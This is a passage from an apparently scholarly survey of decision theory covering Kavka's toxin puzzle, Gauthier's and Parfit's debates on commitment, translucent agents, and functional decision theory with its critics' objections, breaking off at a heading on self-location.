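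The money is harder to win than it first appears, because if you plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, you don't intend to drink the toxin. You at most intend to form that intention. Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests arranging a penalty for not drinking, such as signing a contract that would give everything you own to your least favourite political party, or hiring a hitman to kill you. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the agreement rules out such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. Near midnight you are gritting your teeth and muttering that you will drink the toxin.

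Kavka thinks that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than commands that we give ourselves. If they were commands, you could watch the clock and issue one at midnight. But you have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, and we can't intend whatever we want to, just as we can't believe whatever we want to. He also concludes that reasons for intending can diverge from reasons for acting. We judge an intention both by what it brings about and by whether the intended act is rational, and here the two standards conflict.

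Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, points out that in Newcomb's problem, too, an agent can have a reason to intend to one-box without having a reason to one-box. But the billionaire pays for an intention held at midnight, even if the agent later abandons it. A Newcomb predictor has to be right about the act, so an intention that won't last until the choice may earn the agent nothing.

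Viger and colleagues describe a contestant who convinces herself that she will one-box, infers that she must have convinced the predictor too, and takes both boxes. They reply that her tendency to reason this way would have left signs for the predictor to find.

The puzzle remains even if the scanner is less accurate. Wapner (2024) considers a lie detector that tests a person's statement about their intention, and puts the accuracy of current methods at 70 to 80%. If the detector is 80% accurate for both true and false statements, you have an 80% chance of the million if you intend to drink and say so, and a 20% chance if you only pretend. The intention raises your expected winnings by $600,000, but you still have no reason to drink.

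### Whether it is rational to drink

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that drinking the toxin is rational. He begins with a story adapted from Hume, in which you and your neighbour are farmers. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's a week later, and you would both do better by harvesting together. Your neighbour will help you only if he expects your help in return. He is a good judge of sincerity, and you are a poor deceiver. You don't care about him, and you are moving to Florida after the harvest, so breaking your word wouldn't harm you. If you always choose the act with the best consequences from then on, you won't help him. You know this now, so you can't sincerely assure him that you will, and each of you harvests alone.

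Gauthier concludes that you have been deliberating the wrong way. He thinks we should first ask which way of deliberating makes a person's life go best, counting both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible. An act is rational if that way of deliberating supports it. Someone who can give and keep sincere assurances will get help with the harvest, so keeping the assurance is rational even though breaking it would be better at the time.

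Under his test, an agent should keep a commitment if its life will go better by keeping it than it would have gone had it made no commitment. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so the agent should drink the toxin. Likewise, an agent that committed itself to one-boxing before the scan should leave the $1,000 behind, since it can expect $990,000 instead of $11,000.

Gauthier also imagines that the billionaire would accept a guarantee in which you spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that releases the toxin in the morning. Most people would think a million dollars worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Gauthier argues that making up your mind to drink must then be rational too, since it gets you the same money without the miserable night.

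Gauthier discusses an objector who accepts all this about making up your mind but still thinks it irrational to drink. He suggests the objector might be the philosopher Derek Parfit. The objector argues that it can be rational to make yourself willing to drink even if drinking is irrational, just as it can be rational to make yourself hold a useful belief even if the belief is false. Gauthier grants that this position is consistent, but he complains that it requires a rational person to outwit her own rationality, and he sees no reason to accept such an account when another is available.

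The objector can reply that the billionaire created this predicament by paying for a state of mind. Any way of deliberating does badly if somebody penalises people for using it, so Gauthier's preference for an account that never defeats itself would have little force.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests the idea that acting on a disposition must be rational if acquiring it was. You and I are on a desert island and can see each other's dispositions. You have become someone who always carries out threats, and you plan to make me your slave by threatening to explode a bomb. I can stay free only by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which I do. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If acting on my useful disposition is rational, I should refuse, although I know that refusing will kill us both.

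Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, I may hand over the coconut, because death is presumably worse than what I could have expected without the disposition. The test also led him to give up his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. Carrying out a failed threat normally leaves a person worse off than if they had never made it, so a rational agent can't sincerely make the threat.

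The revision also weakens some useful assurances. In one of Gauthier's examples, harvesting alone is worth 5 to you. Exchanging help is worth 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, or 6.4 on average, so you would like to offer an assurance. But under the test, you need not keep it if you are unlucky. Your neighbour can then expect only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping you, and he gets 9 by working alone, so he refuses. Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to general policies, because a person who loses by keeping one commitment may still be better off than if they had never adopted the policy.

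Mele (1996) criticises Gauthier's answer and a related one by Edward McClennen in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*. Rudy-Hiller (2019) says in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers still disagree about which constraints on intention the puzzle reveals. But Gauthier and his objector agree that before midnight you should, if you can, become someone who will drink. They disagree only about whether you should drink the toxin the next afternoon.

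### Agents whom others can partly read

People read each other's intentions without brain scanners. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at night in the desert. The only other driver nearby will take him home for a large reward, which he can pay only after they arrive. Parfit can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He knows that he never does what will be worse for him, and that paying will be worse for him once he is home. The other driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him there.

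Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the stranded driver, the reward is $1,000, and the other driver judges people correctly 99% of the time. Someone who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, while someone who wouldn't can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The disposition to pay is worth about as much as the disposition to one-box in the running example.

However, the case is harder for EDT than Newcomb's problem is. By the time the driver has to pay, he is at home and knows that he has been rescued. Paying can't give him any further evidence about the rescue, so EDT recommends keeping the money, as CDT does. Before the other driver has judged him, both theories recommend acquiring the disposition to pay. Under Gauthier's test, he should pay, because being home without the $1,000 is better than being stranded. (So does functional decision theory recommend, for a different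 reason.)

Parfit's driver is transparent, but most people are only partly readable, or *translucent*. In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier worked out when a translucent person should become someone who keeps agreements with others who will keep theirs. Let cooperation be worth 2/3 to each side and no deal 1/3. A person who breaks an agreement while the other keeps it gets 1, and the victim gets 0. Let k be the share of keepers in the population. Two keepers who meet recognise each other and cooperate with probability c, and a keeper who meets a breaker falls victim with probability e. In all other encounters there is no deal. The average payoffs are then:

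Keeper: 1/3 + k × c × 1/3 − (1 − k) × e × 1/3

Breaker: 1/3 + k × e × 2/3

Keepers do better whenever

c / e > 2 + (1 − k) / k.

If half the population are keepers, they do better than breakers only if they are more than three times as likely to cooperate with each other as to be exploited by a breaker. With c = 2/3 and e = 1/5, for example, a keeper averages 0.411 and a breaker 0.400. If only one person in ten is a keeper, the ratio must exceed 11. Becoming trustworthy is therefore worthwhile only if people can read each other fairly well, and much better where trustworthy people are rare.

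In a 1987 article, the economist Robert Frank developed a similar idea when he asked whether a self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. In his model, honest and dishonest people differ in some outward sign, such as a tendency to blush, but the sign is unreliable. People deal only with partners who look honest enough. With the payoffs above, an honest person should accept a partner who is more than 50% likely to be honest. When honest people are common, even doubtful-looking partners meet this standard, and dishonest people profit. When honest people are less common, people insist on clearer signs, and fewer dishonest people find partners. A stable population can therefore contain both types.

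Frank's honest people also avoid Kavka's difficulty. A person with a conscience would feel bad about breaking an agreement, so they have a reason to keep it when the time comes. Like the contract to give away $2,000, a conscience changes what the agent stands to gain or lose. The agent in Newcomb's problem cares only about the money, so it would have to acquire the disposition without acquiring this kind of reason to act on it.

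### A prisoner's dilemma with possible detection

Other people may also notice when someone abandons a plan to cooperate. Game theory usually treats players as opaque, meaning that if one player switches strategy, the others keep theirs. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) drops this assumption. In its opening example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued brings a large penalty. A firm's board has to discuss the decision first, and the other firm may hear of it and sue in return. A firm that expects this response does better by not suing if the chance of a leak multiplied by the penalty is greater than the reward. If the penalty is 20 times the reward, not suing is better whenever the chance of a leak is above 5%.

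Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to laboratory games. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player can pay a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. With a cost of $10 and a benefit of $30, the payoffs to one player are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $20 | −$10 |
| Defect | $30 | $0 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays $10 more. Now suppose that you intend to cooperate and think that the other player will cooperate with probability 0.8. You also believe that if you switch to defecting, the other player will notice with probability 0.5 and defect too. Your expected payoffs are:

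Cooperating: 0.8 × $30 − $10 = $14

Defecting: 0.8 × 0.5 × $30 = $12

You should therefore cooperate. If the other player had no chance of noticing, defecting would be worth $24. Write α for the chance of detection, β for the chance that the other player cooperates if you keep to your plan, b for the benefit and c, now, for the cost. Cooperating is worth βb − c, and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is better when

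αβb > c.

With these payoffs and β = 0.8, α must be above about 0.42.

This argument works under CDT as well as EDT. Switching causes the other player to defect, so CDT also recommends cooperating. But the other player must still be able to respond after noticing the switch. If both players have already sealed their choices in envelopes, or a scanner has already read the agent's state, a later change of plan can't cause a response. Translucency therefore gives a causal theorist a reason not to switch before the scan, but no reason to one-box afterwards.

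Capraro and Halpern suggest that this sort of reasoning explains why people cooperate in anonymous experiments. The players sit at computers and can't see each other, so α should be zero. But people may bring habits and beliefs from everyday life, where others often do notice, and they tend to overestimate how easily others can read them. Liars, for example, overestimate how often others can detect their lies. The model correctly predicts that cooperation becomes more common as the benefit rises and less common as the cost rises. However, altruism alone would also produce both trends, so the trends don't show that beliefs about detection cause people to cooperate.

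### Imposing a decision theory on a population

Someone else might choose an agent's decision procedure for it. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) asks which theory a policymaker should promote, perhaps through education, to give the population the highest average payoff. He objects that philosophers often say one theory does better than another in Newcomb's problem without saying what "better" means. He measures a theory by the average payoff if the policymaker sets everyone's decision theory, D, to that theory, which is the expected payoff under do(D) in the notation used earlier.

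Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Everyone who two-boxes gets x, and everyone whom the predictor expects to one-box gets z, so for any theory d,

Average payoff = x × Prob(A = two-boxing | do(D = d)) + z × Prob(P = one-boxing | do(D = d)).

If the policymaker imposes CDT, everyone two-boxes and the first term is x. If the policymaker imposes EDT and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, everyone one-boxes and the first term is zero. The second term depends on how far the choice of theory changes the prediction. Let

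Δ = Prob(P = two-boxing | do(D = CDT)) − Prob(P = two-boxing | do(D = EDT)).

Imposing EDT instead of CDT gains zΔ and loses x, so EDT gives the higher average whenever

Δ > x / z.

In the running example, x / z is 0.001. If the scanner reads D well enough to predict 99% of each group correctly, Δ is 0.98 and EDT comes out ahead by $979,000, the same amount a single agent gains by becoming a one-boxer before the scan. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, teaching people a different decision theory won't change its predictions, so Δ is zero and CDT comes out ahead by $1,000.

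EDT's own recommendation has the same cutoff, but it depends on the correlation between acts and predictions, which can be strong even when Δ is zero. Suppose one-boxers and two-boxers tend to come from different social groups, and the predictor expects one-boxing from half the population. If a policymaker then persuades everyone to follow EDT, they all one-box and average $500,000, because the predictor still fills only half the boxes. If everyone followed CDT instead, they would average $501,000.

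Sjölander's comparison assumes that the followers of each theory have accurate beliefs about the quantities their theory uses. He admits that for EDT this has a "touch of circularity", because the correlation between acts and predictions depends on what people later do. He replies that people form their beliefs before they act, and their acts may then make those beliefs correct. But if everyone one-boxes, there are no two-boxers to compare them with, so it is unclear what would make a belief about the correlation accurate.

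A policymaker might do better still by making people randomise. Suppose the predictor can read each person's probability of two-boxing and bases its prediction on the more likely act, with the usual 1% error. People who two-box with probability 0.49 would get the million 99% of the time and an extra $490 on average, for an expected total of $990,490. Sjölander shows that if the prediction instead varies smoothly with this probability, the best policy may lie somewhere between always one-boxing and always two-boxing. In Nozick's original problem, the predictor removes this advantage by leaving the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise.

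A causal theorist can accept all of these results. Sjölander's measure is itself causal, since it evaluates the effects of setting D, and a policymaker who followed CDT would use it and impose EDT whenever Δ is large enough. But someone standing in front of the boxes can no longer change the D that the scanner has read, so two-boxing still dominates. Gibbard and Harper therefore attribute one-boxers' success to a game that rewards irrationality.

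Viger and colleagues reply that this separates two parts of a single decision. They say the rational course is to commit to one-boxing at the outset and follow through. They compare the decision to a golf swing, in which the follow-through comes after the ball has left the club. A golfer with a sore shoulder might like to stop as soon as she has hit the ball, but if she plans to, she will hit it badly. They accept that if a friend whom the predictor had never examined took the contestant's place at the last minute, the friend should take both boxes.

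The golf swing example is a good argument for committing early, because planning to stop affects how the golfer hits the ball. But it doesn't show that the follow-through itself moves the ball. If she fully intended to follow through, but found after hitting the ball that she could stop, stopping would spare her shoulder and the ball would land in the same place.

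## Choosing the output of a decision procedure

Some decision theorists think that an agent facing the scanner differs from the golfer because, when it deliberates, it runs a procedure whose result the predictor has already worked out. Its choice therefore can't easily differ from the prediction. They advise the agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure, D, wherever that output has effects. This advice is the same before and after the scan, so the agent doesn't need to commit itself in advance.

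### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor and know that both work, but you haven't done the multiplication. Someone tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You should give each number a 50% chance of appearing on either screen, but be almost certain that the screens will match, although no signal can pass between them in time.

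An ordinary causal graph can't represent these beliefs. The calculators may have a common cause, such as the factory that made them, but you already know their complete physical state. Given that knowledge, the two displays would be independent in the graph, and the chance that both show 669,186 would be only 25%. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the answer, with arrows to both displays. The node represents your uncertainty about the result of a computation rather than a physical cause, but it works in the graph like uncertainty about a common cause.

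He then applies this to Newcomb's problem. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. Just after 7 a.m., the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fills the opaque box accordingly. Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. An observer who has seen Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. may still not know what he will do, but expects him to do the same as his copy. The graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's computation, with arrows to his choice and the copy's.

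In the earlier graph for the scanner, the internal state, S, screened off the act from the prediction. But knowing S there meant knowing whether the agent was in a one-boxing or a two-boxing state, which already indicates the likely act. Someone who has only a list of the connections in the agent's brain must still work out which act those connections will produce, so for that person the act can be further evidence about the prediction.

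Under timeless decision theory, the agent compares the possible outputs of its computation and picks the one with the best results. If Andy's computation outputs one-boxing, he and his copy both one-box and he gets the million. This holds even though the copy ran first, because the same computation gives the same output whenever it runs. Andy should one-box even if the copy is inexact, as long as he thinks there is a significant probability that the predictor's computation gives the same output as his.

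### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed this idea into functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function if both compute it. They treat causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one wouldn't change the color of the one in Tokyo.

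In the running example, FDT sets the output of D, which has arrows to both the act and the prediction. Setting it to one-boxing makes the million 99% likely, and setting it to two-boxing makes it 1% likely, so the two acts are worth $990,000 and $11,000, as under EDT. But FDT ignores correlations that don't run through the decision procedure's output. If an imaginary gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does, because people's decision procedures don't affect whether they have the gene.

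Under FDT, one-boxing stays better than two-boxing however certain the agent is of choosing it. An agent that has nearly settled on one-boxing should be about 99% sure that the opaque box is full. But to evaluate switching to two-boxing for the extra $1,000, it has to suppose that its procedure outputs two-boxing, in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty.

FDT and EDT can recommend different actions even when the agent knows its own mind perfectly. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends you a letter only if either the house is sound and you will pay her $1,000 on reading it, or the house is infested and you won't pay. Given the letter, paying is proof that you have no termites, so EDT recommends paying. FDT recommends refusing, because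 your procedure affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. If one house in ten is infested, people who would pay lose $100,900 on average and people who would refuse lose $100,000. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, since the correlation between paying and having no termites comes from the letter and not from anything the agent could learn about itself.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents FDT as a solution to the main counterexamples to both EDT and CDT. In the Damascus story, FDT recommends staying, as EDT does. Setting the decision procedure's output changes both where the agent goes and where Death expects the agent to be, so the agent has no reason to reconsider.

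### When both boxes are transparent

FDT differs most sharply from the older theories when the agent can see the million. In this version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would one-box *on seeing it full*. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, this condition deals with the agents described earlier who falsify whatever prediction they see. The prediction is now about how the agent would respond to seeing the box full, and the agent's decision rule already includes that response.

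If the box is full, CDT and EDT both compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and recommend two-boxing. The predictor foresees this, so agents that follow either theory usually find the box empty. FDT instead compares two ways in which the agent's procedure could respond to a full box. Suppose that on seeing an empty box it would take both and get the $1,000. Then the expected payoffs are:

One-boxing on seeing the million: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

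Two-boxing on seeing the million: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

FDT therefore recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the agent can see the million. The agent uses what it sees to identify which situation it is responding to, but it still considers the possibility of an empty box when it calculates what each response is worth. Decision theorists call this feature *updatelessness*.

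Yudkowsky and Soares point out that leaving the $1,000 here is equivalent to paying the driver who rescued Parfit from the desert, which many people find reasonable. They also object that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the box. An FDT agent would never pay to avoid information in this way. Both arguments show that it is useful to be disposed to one-box before the predictor acts, but they are less persuasive to someone who already sees the million and would be giving up $1,000 for certain.

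### Whether causal decision theory considers impossible acts

Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT imagines alternative actions incorrectly. Suppose an infallible predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and a CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The agent believes it would have got nothing if it had one-boxed, but that could happen only if the infallible predictor had made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. On their reading, CDT changes the agent's physical act but holds fixed the output of the decision procedure that controls it.

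Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He denies that CDT involves anything impossible. He argues that when we ask what would happen if you one-boxed, we are considering a case in which your procedure outputs one-boxing. The predictor may have expected something else, which is possible because it has been wrong before. He adds that the versions of CDT due to Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms don't evaluate impossible propositions, and that even Pearl's probably doesn't.

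This answer is convincing at a scan accuracy of 0.99, but less so if the predictor ran an exact copy of a deterministic agent, because the case would then require the same computation to give two different outputs. Yudkowsky imagines a causal theorist proposing a test in which a force unknown to the predictor presses the button for taking only the opaque box. The agent would get nothing, as CDT implies. But the test shows what happens when something overrides the agent's procedure, and the agent wants to know what that procedure should output.

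FDT also has to consider impossible cases. If a deterministic procedure outputs one-boxing for a given input, it does so as a matter of logic, so "it outputs two-boxing" is false in the same way as a wrong sum. Yudkowsky admits this, but argues that a causal agent imagines worlds it can already see are impossible, while a timeless agent imagines worlds it doesn't yet know are impossible because it hasn't finished deciding.

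Schwarz has three worries about reasoning from such suppositions:

- In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If the procedure's output were different, it would follow that the box was empty, that it was full, and that it contained a round square.
- An agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood while still believing the basic axioms no longer has coherent probabilities.
- It is unclear what to hold fixed. If FDT gave a different output in this problem, it might also do so in others, and the agent might then choose an act here because of its advantages somewhere else.

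Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they lack an account of these suppositions, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison suits an agent that is still undecided, but is less helpful for one that has finished the calculation or read a paper that does it.

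Schwarz wonders why "Functional Decision Theory" doesn't use a simpler supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes here". Agents of that kind are possible, so the agent could suppose this without contradicting mathematics.

### Conditioning or intervening on the rule

The mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues help to separate these issues. In an ordinary causal graph, each node stands for something that happens, such as the act or the prediction. A mechanised graph pairs each of these nodes with a mechanism node, which determines how the original node depends on its causes. The act's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what the agent will do after each possible observation and plays the part of D. An arrow runs from this rule to the prediction's mechanism, because an accurate predictor responds to the rule.

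A decision theory can then either condition on a node or intervene on it. The node can be the act, with the agent's observations taken into account, or the rule, with the observations left out. For interventions, it also matters what the graph represents. Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma against an agent with the same source code as yours. In a physical graph, changing how your copy of the code compiles has no effect on your opponent. In a logical graph, changing what the code compiles into affects you both. This gives six theories:

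| Theory | What the agent does in the graph | Opaque box | Million visible | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act in a logical graph | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule | One-box | One-box | Defect |
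| FDT | Sets the rule in a logical graph | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT recommends one-boxing without any appeal to logic. The predictor responds to the rule, so physically changing the rule changes the prediction, but only if the change happens before the scan. Sjölander's policymaker can change the rule in time, but a causal theorist will deny that an agent standing at the boxes can.

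The theories also differ in what an agent would need to find out to apply them. For EDT, it could watch similar agents and record what they do and how much they get. For CDT, it would need an experiment that assigned acts at random in a way the predictor couldn't foresee, and for updateless CDT, it would need an experiment that assigned rules instead. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could discover the logical dependencies that FDT needs. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, since it seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that philosophers regard as questionable, such as the smoking case.

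The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012, without using logical dependence, that causal decision theorists should one-box. In his models, the agent represents how its decision situation (its beliefs, desires and intentions) causes its act. If the predictor responds to that same situation, one-boxing and drinking Kavka's toxin can both be rational within CDT. MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between his proposal and updateful FDT.

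Spohn's common cause is an ordinary state of mind, so his agent doesn't have to suppose anything mathematically impossible. But a state of mind occurs at a particular time, and the scanner may have read it last week. Spohn therefore has to explain how deciding now can count as settling that earlier state. FDT avoids this problem because a procedure's output doesn't occur at any particular time, but it requires the agent to suppose things that are mathematically impossible.

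### Acting against what the agent can see

The best-known objection to FDT concerns its updatelessness. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes two open boxes, Left and Right. You can see a bomb in Left, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice.

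FDT recommends taking Left. An agent whose procedure outputs Right will almost certainly lose $100, while one whose procedure outputs Left will almost certainly find Left empty and lose nothing. If you consider burning to death as bad as losing V dollars, Left has an expected cost of V divided by 10²⁴ dollars, so it is the better output unless V is more than 10²⁶. MacAskill objects that you know exactly what each box will bring you, and that any plausible decision theory must tell an agent in that position to take the better outcome.

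In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski replies that we should judge the choice by the probabilities that held before the agent saw anything. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and almost no agent that takes Left ever faces a bomb. MacAskill responds with an example in which you expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He says you should obviously choose hummus, whatever your earlier probabilities favoured. Demski answers that the best policy by those probabilities is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer, so his rule also recommends hummus.

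This resolves the sandwich case, but the person looking at the bomb still has to burn for the sake of possibilities they know didn't happen. Another commenter asks what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so the bomb must be there by mistake and even an updateless agent should take Right. If it did see a bomb, you might be the simulation. A commenter on *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* compares the bomb to Parfit's hitchhiker, where FDT's advice to pay the driver seems more attractive, though the comparison may also make paying look worse.

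Schwarz makes a similar objection about blackmail. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz replies that once the threat has arrived, not being blackmailed is "not something you can choose". Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case with larger sums. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage, and makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, someone who refuses loses $900 on average and someone who pays loses $1,000. FDT recommends refusing, even to a victim who has received the threat and knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly. It would recommend paying if her error rate were above 0.1%.

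Whether FDT agents do better therefore depends on how we compare them. FDT agents receive fewer threats, but among agents who have already received one, those who follow CDT do better. Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent with some pride, or some concern for others, so that it prefers refusing to give in. Like Frank's people with a conscience, it would then have a reason to act on the useful disposition. MacAskill would apply CDT separately to acts and to kinds of agent. This lets him say that a person should become someone who cooperates even though defecting is the right act. Gauthier's objector says something similar about the toxin.

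In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So FDT recommends having the child, and he ends up much worse off than if he had followed CDT. One commenter replied that the story requires an endless line of ancestors, each with the same reason. Schwarz answered that he meant that the father's choice was only probably the same, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents did better here.

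An agent could avoid the first two results by following updateful FDT. It would take Right after seeing the bomb and pay after receiving the threat, but it would still one-box when the million was hidden. These objections therefore don't settle whether an agent should treat the output of its procedure as its choice.

### What the scan has to read

Even when the box is opaque, FDT recommends one-boxing only if the prediction depends on the agent's procedure. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only whether you are Scottish or English, in a world where Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. In another of his examples, she paints the visible box your favourite colour, knowing that you will struggle to leave it. Neither method involves anything like running your procedure, so FDT seems to treat the correlation between your choice and her prediction like the one between smoking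 and the gene, and to recommend two-boxing.

Demski suggested that FDT could accept this. MacAskill replied that the theory would lose much of its appeal, since the intuition in favour of one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the predictor worked. But Sjölander's comparison gives a good reason for treating this case differently: teaching people to one-box doesn't change a prediction based on nationality, so its only effect is to cost them $1,000 each. A theory meant to make its followers richer should therefore recommend two-boxing here.

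The agent may not know what the predictor reads. Let w be the probability it assigns to the prediction depending on the output of its decision procedure, and let r be the prediction's accuracy in that case. Assume that otherwise the prediction doesn't depend on the output. The calculation is then the same as for an agent unsure whether it is intervening, with w in place of 1 − q. At r = 0.99, FDT recommends one-boxing if w is above about 0.1%. So an agent should one-box under FDT even if it has no idea how the predictor works, unless it is almost certain that the predictor relies on something that doesn't depend on the output, such as nationality.

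Running the agent's program is the clearest case of dependence. A predictor could instead read the code and prove what it will do without running it. Yudkowsky and Soares would include this, since they allow the predictor's model of the agent to be a simulation, a mental picture or notes on scratch paper. A brain scan that measures a single signal is harder to classify. The signal might be a step in the agent's reasoning about the boxes, so that a different conclusion would have required a different signal. Or it might reflect a lasting trait that happens to be common among one-boxers. The scanner could be equally accurate in both cases, but FDT would recommend one-boxing in the first and two-boxing in the second.

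MacAskill argues that this leads to implausible jumps in FDT's advice. Suppose a physical condition makes people tend to one-box and also, through a blind process, puts money in the box. FDT would recommend two-boxing, as it recommends smoking in the case of the gene. Now suppose instead that someone observes the condition, infers that you will one-box and puts the money in. FDT's supporters would presumably recommend one-boxing. But we could make the observer gradually less sophisticated until it was just part of a blind process, and FDT's advice would have to switch at some point.

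A scanner falls in the middle of this range. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predictors from lesions by saying that a predictor builds a model of the agent and reasons about it, whereas a lesion doesn't. But a simple detector connected to a device that fills the box does no more reasoning than a lesion. A better test would be whether the condition is part of the procedure that produces the choice. That doesn't depend on whether anyone looks at the condition, so FDT would give the same advice in both of MacAskill's cases. However, supporters of FDT would then have to give up the idea that a predictor's intelligence makes the difference.

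Whether the problem is fair also depends on what the scanner reads. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears to do better than its rivals in fair problems, where the payoff depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They agree that it would be unfair to scan an agent's brain and punish it for following CDT, but they think Newcomb's predictor is fair because she responds only to the act she predicts. But a scanner may predict two-boxing because it has detected that the agent follows CDT. It would then leave the box empty in the same cases as a scanner designed to punish CDT agents, except when such an agent was going to one-box for some unusual reason. Schwarz adds that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payoff depends on what is already in the box. He sees no neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always does better than its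 rivals.

### When two processes run the same procedure

FDT also needs a way to tell when two physical processes compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which algorithm either is running beyond how people interpret the symbols. If the same is true of a predictor's simulation, whether you should one-box under FDT depends on an arbitrary choice of how to interpret the simulation's symbols.

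He expects that a general theory of computation would make matters worse, because most such theories allow a single physical process to run many algorithms at once. Some part of the American economy might happen to match the steps of your decision procedure. To evaluate two-boxing, you would then have to imagine a different economy as well as an empty box.

Yudkowsky's treatment of inexact copies suggests a partial answer. The predictor's computation needn't be identical to the agent's, as long as each output of one implies the matching output of the other. Someone who knows how the two calculators' notations correspond can read the answer from either screen, whether or not we say the calculators run the same algorithm. But not every reliable correspondence can be enough. Nationality may also correspond reliably to one-boxing, and an agent that took every such correspondence into account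 would be following EDT.

In his comments on the critique, Demski says that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories. He also thinks that other theories face similar problems. EDT, for example, has serious problems when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. CDT has less need to specify which processes run the same procedure, since it can evaluate an act by what the physical act would cause.

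Deciding whether the predictor and the agent run the same procedure is easiest when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program on the same kind of machine, with the same input, because any reasonable account of computation should count those two runs as one procedure. It is much harder when the predictor works from a few measurements of a brain, because we would first have to decide how much of the agent's procedure those measurements capture.

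## Predictors that simulate the agent

A predictor that runs an exact copy of the agent's program gives the copy the same choice and the same arguments to weigh. Under FDT, the agent should one-box because both runs have the same output. If the copy's experience is just like the agent's, the agent may itself be the copy, which is another reason to one-box and doesn't require a new decision theory.

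### The self-location argument

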